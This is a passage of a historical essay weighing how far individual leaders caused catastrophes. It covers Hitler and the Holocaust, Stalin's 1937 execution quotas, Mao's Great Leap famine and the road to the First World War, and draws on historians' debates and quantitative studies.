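Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's appearances were within one percentage point of zero, as a share of eligible voters. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazi party made its biggest gains, the estimate was slightly negative. Selb and Munzert found a clear gain only in the second round of the 1932 presidential election. Hindenburg had restricted campaigning to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew to 21 appearances. Hertie School's *Hitler’s campaign appearances had little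 effect on election results* puts the gain at one to two percentage points near where he spoke. A two-point gain in every German county would have added fewer than a million votes, and Hindenburg won by about six million.

This is good evidence against the idea that Hitler won Germany over to Nazism through his rallies. It is weaker evidence about his importance as a leader, because the method can detect only effects that differ from place to place. If having Hitler as leader raised the Nazi vote by ten points everywhere, visited and unvisited counties would gain equally, and the estimate would still be zero. Selb and Munzert also note that the speeches may have raised money, recruited members or made the party look energetic. Their data begin in 1927, after Hitler had used his speaking to take over a tiny Munich party and build it up.

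### Who wanted a war

In *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that Hitler's foreign policy was much like that of earlier German statesmen, who had also wanted to undo Versailles and dominate central Europe. Taylor thought Hitler had no timetable and mostly waited for other governments to give him openings. In 1938, for example, Britain pressed Czechoslovakia to give up its German-speaking borderlands. On this account, the war that began in September 1939 was a miscalculation, because Hitler expected Britain and France to back down over Poland as well.

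Taylor's critics, led by the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, replied that Hitler had called for the conquest of land in Russia in *Mein Kampf* and never gave up the idea. They also cited the Hossbach memorandum, an officer's record of a meeting on 5 November 1937. Hitler told his military chiefs and foreign minister that Germany must take living space by force by 1943–45 at the latest, and that he might move against Austria and Czechoslovakia sooner. Taylor dismissed the meeting as a manoeuvre in domestic politics, and pointed out that events did not follow the scenarios Hitler described. Taylor was probably right about Hitler's timing and methods, but he is much less convincing about Hitler's aims, since a leader can improvise while pursuing a fixed goal.

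The Marxist historian Tim Mason gave a structural explanation of the war's timing. He argued that rearmament had produced shortages of labour and raw materials that the regime could relieve only by plunder. The economic historian Richard Overy replied that German leaders in 1939 did not think they faced such a crisis.

Whatever the economic pressures, several powerful Germans opposed the risks Hitler wanted to take. At the meeting in November 1937, the war minister Werner von Blomberg, the army commander Werner von Fritsch and the foreign minister Konstantin von Neurath raised objections. According to the chronology in Evans's *The Nature of the Third Reich*, the economics minister Hjalmar Schacht, who wanted slower rearmament, resigned that month, and the other three had lost their posts by February 1938. Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, finds it hard to see who could have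 restrained Hitler after that.

Some senior officials still tried to prevent war. Ludwig Beck, the army's chief of staff, resigned in August 1938 over the plan to attack Czechoslovakia. His successor, Franz Halder, joined a plot to overthrow Hitler if he ordered the attack, but the plot collapsed when the Munich agreement gave Hitler the Czechoslovak borderlands without a fight. Hermann Göring, the second most powerful man in the regime, helped to arrange that agreement and sought another through a Swedish go-between in August 1939. The new foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, instead encouraged Hitler to fight.

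Poland was a more popular target, because the generals wanted back the land that Germany had lost to it. A different German leader might well have attacked Poland, but probably not if it meant war with Britain and France in 1939. Hitler also had a personal reason to start the war that year, which a successor would not have had. On 22 August he told his commanders that everything depended on him, that probably no one would ever again have the German people's confidence as he did, and that a criminal or a lunatic could kill him at any time.

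By 1941 Hitler's choices were much closer to those of the men around him. Germany had beaten France in six weeks, and few senior generals opposed invading the Soviet Union. Halder had started studying a campaign in the east before Hitler told him to prepare one. The outbreak of war in 1939 therefore depended more on Hitler himself than its expansion in 1941 did, though his earlier successes had helped persuade the generals.

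### Intentionalists and functionalists

Mason's 1981 essay also gave the two sides in the debate over the Holocaust their usual names. *Intentionalists* explain the murder of the Jews mainly by Hitler's long-held purpose, which the American historian Lucy Dawidowicz traced back to 1918. *Functionalists* explain the murder mainly by how the Nazi state worked, with rival agencies pushing one another towards ever more extreme measures.

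The German historian Hans Mommsen, the best-known functionalist, called Hitler "in some respects a weak dictator". He meant that Hitler avoided decisions, disliked taking sides between subordinates and often approved what others had started, not that anyone could defy him with impunity. Martin Broszat, another German historian, argued in 1977 that there had probably never been a single order to kill all the Jews. In his view, officials deported Jews to places that could not or would not take them, then began to kill them as a way out of a crisis the officials had created, and local killing grew into a programme.

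Neither account easily explains all the evidence. According to a later review in The New York Review of Books, between 1939 and early 1941 the Nazis planned to expel Europe's Jews first to the Lublin district of Poland, then to Madagascar and finally to Siberia. Any of these schemes would have killed enormous numbers of people, but they are hard to reconcile with a settled plan to murder every Jew in Europe. The functionalists can explain why policy kept becoming more extreme, but less easily why it kept moving in the direction Hitler had advocated since the 1920s.

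### How people worked towards the Führer

Kershaw's account tries to solve both problems. Its name comes from a phrase in a routine speech that Werner Willikens, an official in the food ministry, gave in February 1934. Willikens said that the Führer could hardly order from above everything he intended, so everyone had a duty "to work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish". He added that anyone who did this well would one day find that his work had suddenly become law.

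The process, as Kershaw describes it, runs roughly as follows.

1. Hitler proclaims large, vague aims, such as purifying the race or removing the Jews from Germany. He rarely says how to achieve them.
2. He also neglects the ordinary business of government. He dislikes reading files, and the cabinet stops meeting. In October 1938 Hans Lammers, his link with the ministries, had to beg for an appointment to discuss urgent matters that had been piling up for more than six weeks.
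3. Party bosses, ministries and the SS have overlapping powers and no forum for settling disputes. Success depends on Hitler's favour, so ambitious people guess what he would like and compete to supply it.
4. Hitler approves a proposal, or lets it go ahead. A man who has gone too far in the right direction seldom suffers for it, while someone who urges caution risks looking disloyal.
5. Each new measure removes a barrier, and the next round of proposals starts from there.

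The fourth step gives the process its direction. Competition between officials does not normally lead to murder, but it did in Germany because Hitler, who handed out the rewards, wanted a racial war.

Hitler, for example, told the party bosses of the annexed Polish territories that he asked only that their territories be completely German after ten years. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, began competing to finish first. In May 1942 Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. Other officials thought Hitler should decide, but Greiser said there was no need to ask, because Hitler had already told him to deal with the Jews as he saw fit. Hitler also authorised the murder of disabled and mentally ill Germans in a few lines on his private notepaper, and by mid-1941 more than 70,000 were dead.

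Many people who helped the regime had little interest in Nazi doctrine. Kershaw mentions businessmen who wanted to ruin a competitor, citizens who denounced neighbours to settle scores, and doctors who saw a chance to put old ideas about eugenics into practice. They were replaceable because plenty of others wanted the same advantages.

Kershaw thinks Hitler was not replaceable. He had come to embody the Nazi movement's beliefs, so nobody could challenge him on fundamentals and still claim to be a good Nazi. He never let the party set up a body to choose his successor, and no other Nazi leader had comparable authority. In Kershaw's account, Hitler had enormous influence while doing remarkably little work, so counting the orders he signed would miss most of his importance.

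One weakness of the account is that it can fit almost any evidence. Hitler's orders count as evidence that he was leading, but anything done without an order can be explained as others working towards him. To see how much he mattered to the genocide, we need to look for decisions that his subordinates could not or would not have taken alone.

### The documents of 1941 and 1942

No one has found a written order from Hitler to kill the Jews of Europe, and most historians doubt that he gave one. They have to infer the decision from letters, diaries, appointment books and the construction of the camps.

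Some of this evidence fits the functionalist account well. In July 1941 Rolf-Heinz Höppner, an SS official in Posen, wrote to Adolf Eichmann that there might not be enough food for Jews who could not work, and that it might be most humane to kill them with some quick-acting agent. Höppner was making a suggestion, not passing on an order, and he himself thought it partly fantastic. German units in the Soviet Union at first shot mainly Jewish men, but from mid-August they also killed women, children and old people. According to *December 12, 1941* (Aly, 1997), about a million Jews were dead by that date.

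Other evidence points to Hitler. He approved the deportation of Jews from Germany in September 1941, after local party leaders had pressed for it. When trainloads of German Jews reached Minsk, the Nazi commissioner there was willing to see local Jews killed, but in December he asked for official permission to kill people from "our cultural circle". Local officials had greatly expanded the killing on their own initiative, but in this case the commissioner would not act without a decision from above.

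In 1997 the German historian Christian Gerlach argued that Hitler had announced his decision to murder all the Jews of Europe on 12 December 1941, when he addressed about fifty senior party leaders in his private rooms. The Japanese had attacked Pearl Harbor five days earlier, and Germany had just declared war on the United States. Goebbels wrote in his diary that Hitler had decided to make a clean sweep. He recalled Hitler's prophecy of January 1939 that a world war would bring the annihilation of the Jews, and wrote that the world war had now come.

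Gerlach cited the events around his date as evidence for it. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the SS security apparatus, had called a conference at Wannsee, near Berlin, for 9 December. Gerlach thinks it was originally meant to deal with problems in deporting German Jews. Heydrich postponed it, and when it met on 20 January 1942 its subject was the "final solution" for all of Europe. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, met Hitler on 18 December and noted beside the words "Jewish question" that the Jews were "to be exterminated as partisans". Brayard's *To Be Exterminated as Partisans* examines this note in detail. Meanwhile, those who had organised the gassing of disabled Germans were arranging to transfer their staff to the new camps.

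There are reasons to doubt that Hitler announced the murder of every Jew in Europe on 12 December. Mommsen said that Gerlach had gone astray and was using outdated methods. Hans Frank, the governor of occupied Poland, returned from Berlin and told his officials on 16 December that the Jews must disappear, but he also said that he could neither shoot nor poison 3.5 million of them and did not yet know how it would happen. Goebbels, one of Hitler's closest associates, heard the speech on 12 December but seems not to have understood it as such an announcement, since on 7 March 1942 he was still writing that the Jews might go to Madagascar after the war.

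The way the camps were built suggests that the decision took shape in stages. Work on Belzec, in eastern Poland, began in the autumn of 1941, but at first the camp could kill only about 500 people a day. The Germans closed it after six weeks and rebuilt it to kill 2,000 a day. The historian Peter Longerich, in evidence published by Holocaust Denial on Trial, says the whole system began working only in July 1942, more than a year after the first mass shootings.

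Few historians now hold either of the original positions in full. Most accept that Hitler had no blueprint for genocide when he took power, that local initiatives mattered a great deal, and that his approval was essential at the main turning points. They still disagree about the timing of the decision for genocide. Brayard writes that most place it at the end of 1941, probably in December, but others prefer the summer or early autumn, and some see no single moment. Gerlach himself now says, in *From mass murder to comprehensive annihilation* (2016), that the Nazis did not decide on extermination all at once.

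### Whether anyone else would have done it

Milton Himmelfarb's *Commentary* article *No Hitler, no Holocaust* (1984) argued that the Holocaust required both antisemitism and Hitler. According to Rosenfeld (2013), countless scholars have since made the same point. They include Hitler's biographer Volker Ullrich, who thinks a military government would probably have passed anti-Jewish laws but would never have attempted extermination.

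Himmelfarb's claim is stronger the earlier we imagine Hitler dying. If he had died in 1932, conservatives and generals would probably have governed Germany, and nothing in their plans resembled Auschwitz. If he had died in the summer of 1942, Himmler and Heydrich's organisation would already have had the camps, the staff and the timetables, and the killing would have continued unless a successor stopped it. Between these dates Hitler became steadily less necessary to the killing, because he had filled the state with people who would carry it on.

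### The men who did the shooting

Hitler killed none of the victims himself. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the American historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 German policemen that carried out some of the killing, using statements that prosecutors took from its members in the 1960s. Most were middle-aged men from Hamburg who were too old for the army. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them that they had to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Visibly upset, he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, and the rest of the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

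More men dropped out once the shooting began. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of those assigned to the firing squads got out of it without serious punishment. The battalion eventually shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka death camp. Browning attributes the men's participation mainly to pressure to conform, deference to authority and the brutalising effect of war, though they had also lived through years of racist propaganda. Many did not want to leave the killing to their comrades or look like cowards.

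Daniel Goldhagen, an American political scientist, used many of the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) but concluded that the men killed because they thought it was right. In his view, German culture had long held an "eliminationist" antisemitism, which Hitler only had to release. He pointed to cruelty that the men had not been ordered to commit, and to men who posed for photographs with their victims.

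Goldhagen was right that pressure alone does not explain gratuitous cruelty. But his explanation does not easily account for the Lithuanian, Latvian and Ukrainian auxiliaries who also killed Jews, or for the Germans who killed disabled Germans and Soviet prisoners. It also fits poorly with the historian Saul Friedländer's findings about the 1930s. According to The New York Review of Books, Friedländer concluded that most Germans accepted the segregation of Jews but shied away from widespread violence against them. Many ignored party instructions and kept shopping in Jewish stores.

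Both accounts suggest that individual policemen were replaceable. Whether they acted from conformity or belief, the regime could find enough of them. At Józefów, the men who dropped out did not change the outcome, because others took their places.

### Obedience in the laboratory

Browning drew on experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers that the study was about memory. Each had to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising by 15 each time. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue, using up to four set phrases. In the first published version (1963), 26 of 40 men, or 65 percent, went to 450 volts, and none stopped before 300.

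Small changes in the situation had large effects. When the victim sat in the same room, 40 percent of volunteers went to the end. When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, about 21 percent did, and when two other supposed volunteers refused to go on, only 10 percent did. When the volunteer did a subsidiary task while someone else pressed the switch, more than 90 percent continued to the end. This last role most resembles that of the many officials who drew up lists and scheduled trains.

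Ethical rules now prevent a full repetition of Milgram's experiment. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial one, in which he stopped each session after 150 volts, the point at which the victim first demands to be let out. Of his 40 volunteers, 70 percent were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent in the matching version of Milgram's study. In Milgram's data, 79 percent of those who passed this point had gone on to the end, so Burger thought that willingness to pass it was a reasonable guide to full obedience. He screened out people who might find the experience distressing, which may have affected the result.

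Later researchers have questioned whether Milgram was measuring obedience at all. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people kept giving shocks because they believed in the study's scientific purpose and identified with the experimenter. They point out that the experimenter's only phrase that sounds like a direct order ("You have no other choice, you must go on") was the least effective. Gina Perry, who searched Milgram's archive, found that the experimenter often departed from his script and that many volunteers suspected a trick. She and her colleagues later reported that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop.

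The experiments still show that people may hurt someone they do not hate when an authority that seems legitimate asks them to. But Milgram's volunteers spent under an hour in a laboratory and were told the shocks would do no lasting damage, while the men of Battalion 101 knowingly killed people for months. Haslam and Reicher's interpretation fits the policemen better than blind obedience does. It also fits Kershaw's officials, who did more than they were ordered to because they shared the regime's aims or wanted its approval.

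### Thirteen minutes in Munich

Georg Elser, a carpenter from south-western Germany, acted alone in trying to kill Hitler before most of these killings took place. He spent more than thirty nights hiding in the Munich beer hall where Hitler spoke every November, hollowing out a pillar behind the platform, and put a time bomb inside. It exploded at 9.20 p.m. on 8 November 1939 and killed eight people. Hitler had left thirteen minutes earlier because fog had ruled out a flight to Berlin and he had shortened his speech to catch a train.

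Germany was by then at war with Britain and France, and it had divided Poland with the Soviet Union. If Hitler had died, Göring, whom he had named as his successor in September, would probably have taken over. Göring had tried to avoid war with Britain. The army's leaders thought Hitler's plan for an early attack on France was reckless, and the army's commander had tried to talk him out of it three days before the explosion. A new government would therefore have had good reasons to seek a settlement, though the British would have been unlikely to let Germany keep Poland.

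Hitler's death would not have ended the persecution. SS units were already shooting Jews and members of the Polish elite, and the murder of disabled people had begun. Göring himself had organised the plunder of Germany's Jews after the pogrom of November 1938. But Nazi policy was still to expel the Jews. If Kershaw and Ullrich are right about Hitler's role, the attempt to kill every Jew in Europe would probably not have followed, especially if his successors had not invaded the Soviet Union, where the mass shootings of whole communities began.

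If Kershaw is right, the regime also might not have lasted long without Hitler. Göring would have inherited Hitler's office but not his authority over the party, the SS and the army, and a struggle among them could have ended in military rule. But many Germans would have mourned Hitler as a martyr. The historian Joachim Fest wrote in 1973 that if Hitler had died at the end of 1938, few would have hesitated to call him one of the greatest German statesmen.

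A successful bomb would not have isolated Hitler's importance either, because it might also have killed Goebbels and Himmler. They had come to hear him speak and left when he did, less than a quarter of an hour before the explosion.

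## Terror and famine under Stalin and Mao

The Soviet and Chinese Communist parties ruled for decades after Stalin and Mao died, so we can compare each man with successors who shared his ideology. We can't do this for Hitler, because the Nazi party barely outlasted him. In China we can also compare provinces and counties, which all answered to Mao but had different officials and harvests.

### Killing by quota

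In the summer of 1937 Stalin expected a war and wanted to destroy anyone who might side with an invader. He was especially suspicious of former *kulaks*, supposedly rich peasants whom the state had deported a few years earlier while taking over their farms. Many had since escaped or finished their terms and gone home. On 2 July the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, told regional party and police chiefs to register these people, along with returning criminals. Each region had five days to report how many of them it proposed to shoot and how many to imprison.

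*The Great Terror*, a chapter of *Stalin's Loyal Executioner*, describes how regional reports became quotas for executions and imprisonment. Nikita Khrushchev, who then led the party in Moscow, reported that his province had registered 41,305 people, 8,500 of them for execution. Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the secret police (the NKVD), collected the regions' figures, adjusted them, and made them the quotas in his Order No. 00447 of 30 July, which called for 75,950 executions and 193,000 sentences of eight to ten years in camps or prisons.

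Local police groups compiled lists of suspects, arrested them and wrote short indictments. A *troika*, usually made up of the regional police chief, the party secretary and a prosecutor, then decided who would die. The country's chief prosecutor told his subordinates that they did not need to follow legal procedure.

Regions could ask Moscow for larger quotas, and Yezhov encouraged them to. He told the new police chief in Smolensk that he could have any quota he needed, because it was "better too far than not far enough". Western Siberia had proposed 10,924 executions, but the order allowed it 5,000. By early October its troika had sentenced almost 14,000 people to death. *NKVD Order No. 00447* (Orton, 2023) reports that the operation was supposed to take four months but lasted fifteen. The police killed nearly 400,000 people, about five times the original quota, and sent another 350,000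 to camps.

### Who raised the numbers

The American historian J. Arch Getty argues that much of the pressure for this operation came from regional party secretaries. The 1936 constitution had given former kulaks the vote, and Getty believes Stalin planned to let several candidates compete in elections. On his account, the secretaries feared losing power, so they made Stalin drop this plan and pressed him to approve mass arrests.

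Oleg Khlevniuk, a Russian historian of the Stalin period, rejects Getty's argument in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up* (2015). He says nobody has found evidence that Stalin intended real elections or that any regional secretary could dictate terms to him, and that Getty does not explain how mass arrests would have protected the secretaries from an election. In Khlevniuk's view, the terror rose and fell with directives from Moscow. He puts the total for October 1936 to November 1938, including other operations and purges, at 1.7 million arrests and 740,000 death sentences.

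The way the terror ended supports Khlevniuk. Stalin halted the mass operations in November 1938. He also dismissed Yezhov, who was executed in 1940. Gregory writes in *Lenin's Brain* that Stalin needed Yezhov as a scapegoat. The security police's records list about 1,100 political death sentences in 1936, more than 680,000 in 1937 and 1938 together, and about 2,600 in 1939. If local chiefs had been forcing Stalin to act, he could hardly have stopped them so abruptly. His reasons for stopping are less clear, and the historians Bordyugov and Yunge, whose work eesti.ca describes, call the question open.

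Local officials greatly influenced how many people died, because most of the executions came from increases to the original quotas. It is hard to say how far they acted from ambition and how far from fear. At a conference in July 1937 Yezhov reportedly threatened police chiefs who were too slow, and the police arrested several regional chiefs that month. Another participant recalled his colleagues trying to outdo one another with enormous figures. Both accounts come from men who were under arrest in 1939, and the first is wrong about some details. But fear and ambition would have had much the same effect, since a chief who asked for a larger quota looked both loyal and energetic. Soviet police chiefs had explicit quotas to exceed, unlike the Nazi officials Kershaw describes, who had to guess what Hitler wanted.

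Individual police chiefs were easy to replace. The chief in Omsk, E. P. Salyn, is said to have protested against the quotas. Yezhov dismissed him a week before issuing the order, and the police arrested him in August. Omsk's original quota was 3,500 people, including those to be sent to camps. By December a later chief was reporting a figure of 11,050.

### From false harvests to starvation

In China, the quotas that led to mass death were for grain. Mao began the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to raise farm and industrial output quickly. The state had already taken over the land and banned private trade in food, and it now made peasants eat in communal kitchens. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) and *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describe how these policies led to famine.

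1. Local officials competed to announce miraculous harvests, which they called "satellites". Reported national grain output was 88 percent too high in 1958 and 59 percent too high in 1959.
2. The state raised the amount of grain each place had to deliver. It claimed 80 to 90 percent of any surplus, so an official who had invented a surplus then had to find the grain.
3. Real output fell, because of bad weather and because the Leap moved workers from the fields into industry. Between 1957 and 1959 the harvest shrank by 13 percent, while the state increased the amount it took by 40 percent.
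4. When villages could not deliver, officials accused them of hiding grain. They searched homes, detained heads of households and withheld rations.
5. In early 1960 the communal kitchens ran out of food. The state did not let peasants move elsewhere, and the old and the very young died in the greatest numbers.

The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up its reserves and buying more abroad.

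Estimates of deaths in China's Great Leap Forward famine range from 16.5 million (Ansley Coale, 1981) through 30 million (Judith Banister, 1987) to 45 million (Frank Dikötter, 2010). They differ partly because researchers have to guess how many deaths local officials failed to record and how many people would have died in normal years.

### The warning at Lushan

In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort in southern China. Mao had criticised some of the Leap's excesses that spring, and the meeting was supposed to continue correcting them. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a private letter about the campaign's failures. Mao had it circulated and attacked Peng in front of their colleagues. He said that if the army followed Peng, he would go to the countryside and raise another. Mao then had Peng dismissed and began a new purge of officials who might share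 Peng's doubts.

This was probably the best chance to prevent the worst of the famine, because the state would not collect that year's grain until about November. Meng and colleagues write that Peng was the only senior leader known to have warned of a possible famine. They think the government could have taken less grain and saved lives if the other leaders had listened.

In He and Wu's data, 18 people per thousand died in the average county in 1959, 28 in 1960 and 16 in 1961. If the normal rate was about 12, around 60 percent of the excess deaths in those three years came in 1960, when villagers were living on what was left after the collection that followed Lushan.

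Another leader might have heeded Peng's warning. Liu Shaoqi, Mao's deputy, said in 1962 that the disaster was largely man-made, which suggests he might have listened. But Liu sided with Mao at Lushan, and by 1962 millions of deaths had made the failure much harder to deny. In 1959 many leaders did not believe the bad reports, or blamed any shortages on weak enforcement of collective farming. A correction at Lushan would probably have saved a great many people, but a leader would have had to convince sceptical colleagues and change the quotas within a few months.

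### Why more grain could mean more deaths

The places that grew the most food per person often lost the most people in the famine. Meng and colleagues start their explanation with the state's quotas. The state based them on past harvests, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not easily adjust them when a harvest failed, since verifying the size of a harvest often took more than a year.

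Suppose, with invented numbers, that two regions have equal populations. Each needs 100 units of grain for its people to do heavy work and 65 for them to survive. The state expects the first region to grow 200 units and the second 120, so it plans to take 100 from the first and 20 from the second. Then both harvests fall by 20 percent, to 160 and 96. If the state takes the planned amounts, the more productive region is left with 60 units and starves, while the other is left with 76 and survives. Together they have 136 units, which would keep everyone alive if shared equally.

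Meng and colleagues tested this explanation in 19 provinces that accounted for about 87 percent of famine deaths. They did not trust the harvest reports from the Leap, so they used each province's weather, soil, land area and rural population to estimate how much food it should have grown. In normal years, they found no significant relationship between food production per person and deaths. During the famine, provinces that should have grown more food had more deaths. They had no county death records from the time, so they used the 1990 census to count the survivors from each birth year. Across 511 counties, those with better growing conditions tended to have fewer survivors among people born around the famine.

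Meng and colleagues estimate that the rigid quota system explains 32 to 43 percent of famine deaths. This is a rough calculation, and their view that the countryside as a whole had enough food is open to question. They calculate that rural people kept an average of 2,329 calories per person per day from the 1959 harvest, compared with about 804 needed to stay alive. The 804 figure seems very low for people who had to live on it for months, although 2,329 calories would have been enough even for heavy work. But He and Wu's county records suggest that people had less, since the average county kept under 165 kilograms of grain per person in the famine years, or about 1,600 calories a day. The overall shortage may therefore have been worse than Meng and colleagues think, but that would not explain why productive places suffered more.

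### Ambitious and frightened officials

*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) looks to officials' careers to explain why some took more grain than others, a difference the quota system does not account for. Some provincial leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee, while others were only alternates. The next rank above full member was the Politburo, which was almost closed to anyone who had not fought in the revolution (Farley, 2011, *Displays of Loyalty*). An alternate could still hope to become a full member, so he had more to gain by impressing his superiors.

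Kung and Chen reported that provinces led by alternate members of the Central Committee scored about 3 percent higher on their measure of excessive grain collection and had about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people. They wrote that political rank alone could explain nearly 17 percent of the excess death rate.

These numbers are no longer reliable. The *American Political Science Review*, which published the study, warned in its *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the study may contain errors that undermine its main findings. The original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) tested the idea again by comparing full members and alternates just above and just below the line between the two ranks, who should have been alike in most other ways. The gap in grain collection between these officials was three times as large as the gap between all full members and all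 alternates. This design is better, but Kung also co-wrote the original study, so the result is not independent confirmation.

He and Wu find evidence that fear also mattered. In 1957, shortly before the Leap, the party had labelled nearly half a million people "rightists" and punished them, often for criticising its policies. Using the number of victims in each of 1,389 counties, He and Wu estimate that an increase from 55 victims to 226 made a county 11 percentage points more likely to leave its people with less than a basic grain ration. In a famine year, the same increase would raise the average death rate from 26 to 28 per thousand. Officials in heavily purged counties also exaggerated their harvests more. The study is still a draft, and counties with more victims may have differed in other ways, but its findings fit what the Soviet police chiefs did in 1937.

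We can't add the percentages from these studies and assign the rest of the deaths to Mao. Suppose a village starves only because its quota is too high and its party secretary is too frightened to say so. Either a lower quota or a braver secretary would have saved the village, so each cause accounts for all the deaths. Comparisons within China also can't measure Mao's overall effect, because he ruled every province. The comparison of counties Hitler visited with those he did not has the same limitation.

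Mao also influenced the other two causes. He ordered the purge that frightened county officials, and Kung suggests that he promoted some radicals just before the Leap to spur on their colleagues. He was less personally responsible for the system of fixed quotas. That system remained largely unchanged after 1961, but the state took far less grain, about 10 percent of the harvest in 1965 compared with almost 30 percent in 1960, and there was no second famine. The quota system therefore seems to have been deadly mainly when targets were very high, and Mao could influence the targets more than anyone else.

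### After Stalin and Mao

Stalin died of a stroke on 5 March 1953. His successors kept one-party rule, collective farms and the secret police, but they killed far fewer people. Soviet troops killed about 2,500 Hungarians while crushing the uprising of 1956, and soldiers shot about two dozen strikers in the Russian city of Novocherkassk in 1962. When Khrushchev defeated his main rivals in 1957, he gave them minor jobs instead of having them shot. After a bad harvest in 1963 he bought grain abroad, whereas Stalin had exported grain during the famines of 1932–33 and 1946–47.

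China changed in a similar way after Mao died in 1976. Mao had started another violent campaign, the Cultural Revolution, in 1966, and it probably killed more than a million people. Deng Xiaoping, who emerged as leader in the late 1970s, dismantled the communes and let families farm their own plots again. He was still willing to use force, and in 1989 the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, while clearing protesters from Beijing. But nothing under Deng killed nearly as many people as the Leap or the Cultural Revolution.

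These comparisons are strong evidence that communist ideology and one-party rule were not enough to produce killing on Stalin's or Mao's scale. The timing of the two deaths had little to do with political events, as in the studies of leaders who died in office. But several things besides the leaders changed, so the comparisons do not show that the two men's personalities made the difference.

Stalin's successors had seen what the terror and famine did, and they knew that unlimited power in one man's hands put their lives at risk. No Soviet leader after 1953 had Stalin's authority, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964. The successors also faced different problems. The state had already broken the peasants' resistance to collective farming, and by the 1950s the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and much less reason to fear an invasion like the one Stalin expected in 1937.

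The level of killing also changed greatly while each man was still in power. Political executions fell by more than 99 percent between 1938 and 1939, though Stalin's personality presumably changed little. Mao was still the party's leader when the state cut its grain quotas and ended the famine. Even if Althaus and Baumann are right that both men were cruel, their cruelty can't explain these changes by itself.

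The successors had helped carry out the earlier policies. In 1937 Khrushchev told Stalin how many people his province had registered for execution, and Deng managed the purge of "rightists" in 1957. Lavrenti Beria, who replaced Yezhov as head of the secret police, is an even clearer example. He had overseen torture and mass executions for years, but within weeks of Stalin's death he proposed an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, mostly people with short sentences. Beria was competing for power and needed support, so he had good reason to be lenient. His colleagues still feared him enough to arrest him that June, and they had him shot in December.

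## Single decisions in crises: 1914, 1962 and 1994

Stalin's terror and Mao's famine went on long enough for each man to reconsider many times. In a crisis, people may have only days or even minutes to decide, and one shot or one order can set off a catastrophe. A *trigger* is the event that sets it off, as distinct from the conditions that make the event dangerous. As with Spencer's detonator, how much a trigger mattered depends on how many others were likely and how long the dangerous conditions would have lasted. We can't work out either of these for a particular killing from the average effect of assassinations.

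### A wrong turning in Sarajevo

On 28 June 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, visited Sarajevo, the capital of Bosnia. Six armed conspirators who wanted to free Bosnia from Austrian rule were waiting along his route. One threw a bomb, which bounced off the archduke's car and exploded near the car behind. After a reception at the town hall, the archduke decided to visit an officer wounded by the bomb. His hosts changed the route for safety, but nobody told the driver, who turned into a side street as originally planned. When the governor shouted at him to stop, the car halted in front of Gavrilo Princip, a 19-year-old conspirator. Princip shot the archduke and his wife dead.

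The American political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2009) uses counterfactuals to argue that the First World War was contingent, meaning it could easily not have happened. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand was easy to avoid. Meynell, in *The Uncertainties of Contingency*, quotes Lebow's remark that most royal processions keep to their intended routes. But this is weak evidence that the war was contingent, because some other event might have started it.

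Lebow's better argument is that the war depended on Franz Ferdinand's death at that time. The archduke was the most powerful opponent of war in Vienna. The Austrian chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, proposed attacking Serbia about 25 times in 1913 alone, and Franz Ferdinand helped block him. Evans (2014), reviewing Lebow's *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives! A World Without World War I*, recalls that the archduke's grandson also thought his grandfather would have prevented the war, though the grandson was not a neutral witness. The murder also outraged the Austrian and German emperors, who had both backed away from war in earlier Balkan crises.

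The timing mattered because German generals thought they could still beat Russia in 1914 but not after about 1917, when Russia would have finished enlarging its army and railways. Lebow thinks Germany would then have had to abandon its plan for a quick attack on France, which would have made a general war less likely. This is plausible, but the approaching deadline could also have made German generals more eager to fight in 1915 or 1916.

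### German aims and many decision-makers

The structural explanation for the war starts with alliances and war plans that did not depend on Princip. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and France with Russia, while Britain had looser ties to France and Russia. Germany's only plan for a war with Russia began with an invasion of France through Belgium, so a war in the east would immediately become a war in the west as well.

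The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) that Germany's leaders wanted to dominate Europe and deliberately risked a general war in July 1914. He later drew attention to a December 1912 meeting at which the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". If Fischer was right, Princip only supplied a pretext. But the Kaiser did not invite his chancellor to that meeting, and Germany did not go to war over the Balkan crises of 1913. Fischer's explanation also depends partly on the ambitions of a fairly small group.

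Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) divides responsibility for the war among several governments. Monarchs, ministers, ambassadors and generals competed to control foreign policy, and governments often misjudged what other governments would do. Clark thinks the war was improbable until it happened.

If Clark's account is right, individuals still mattered a great deal, because an outcome that needs many people to choose in a particular way is easy to prevent. Suppose war required six decisions, each with an 80 percent chance of going the way it did. If the decisions were independent, the chance that all six would go that way was only 26 percent. Changing any one of them would have kept the peace, at least for a while.

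### Chances to stop in July

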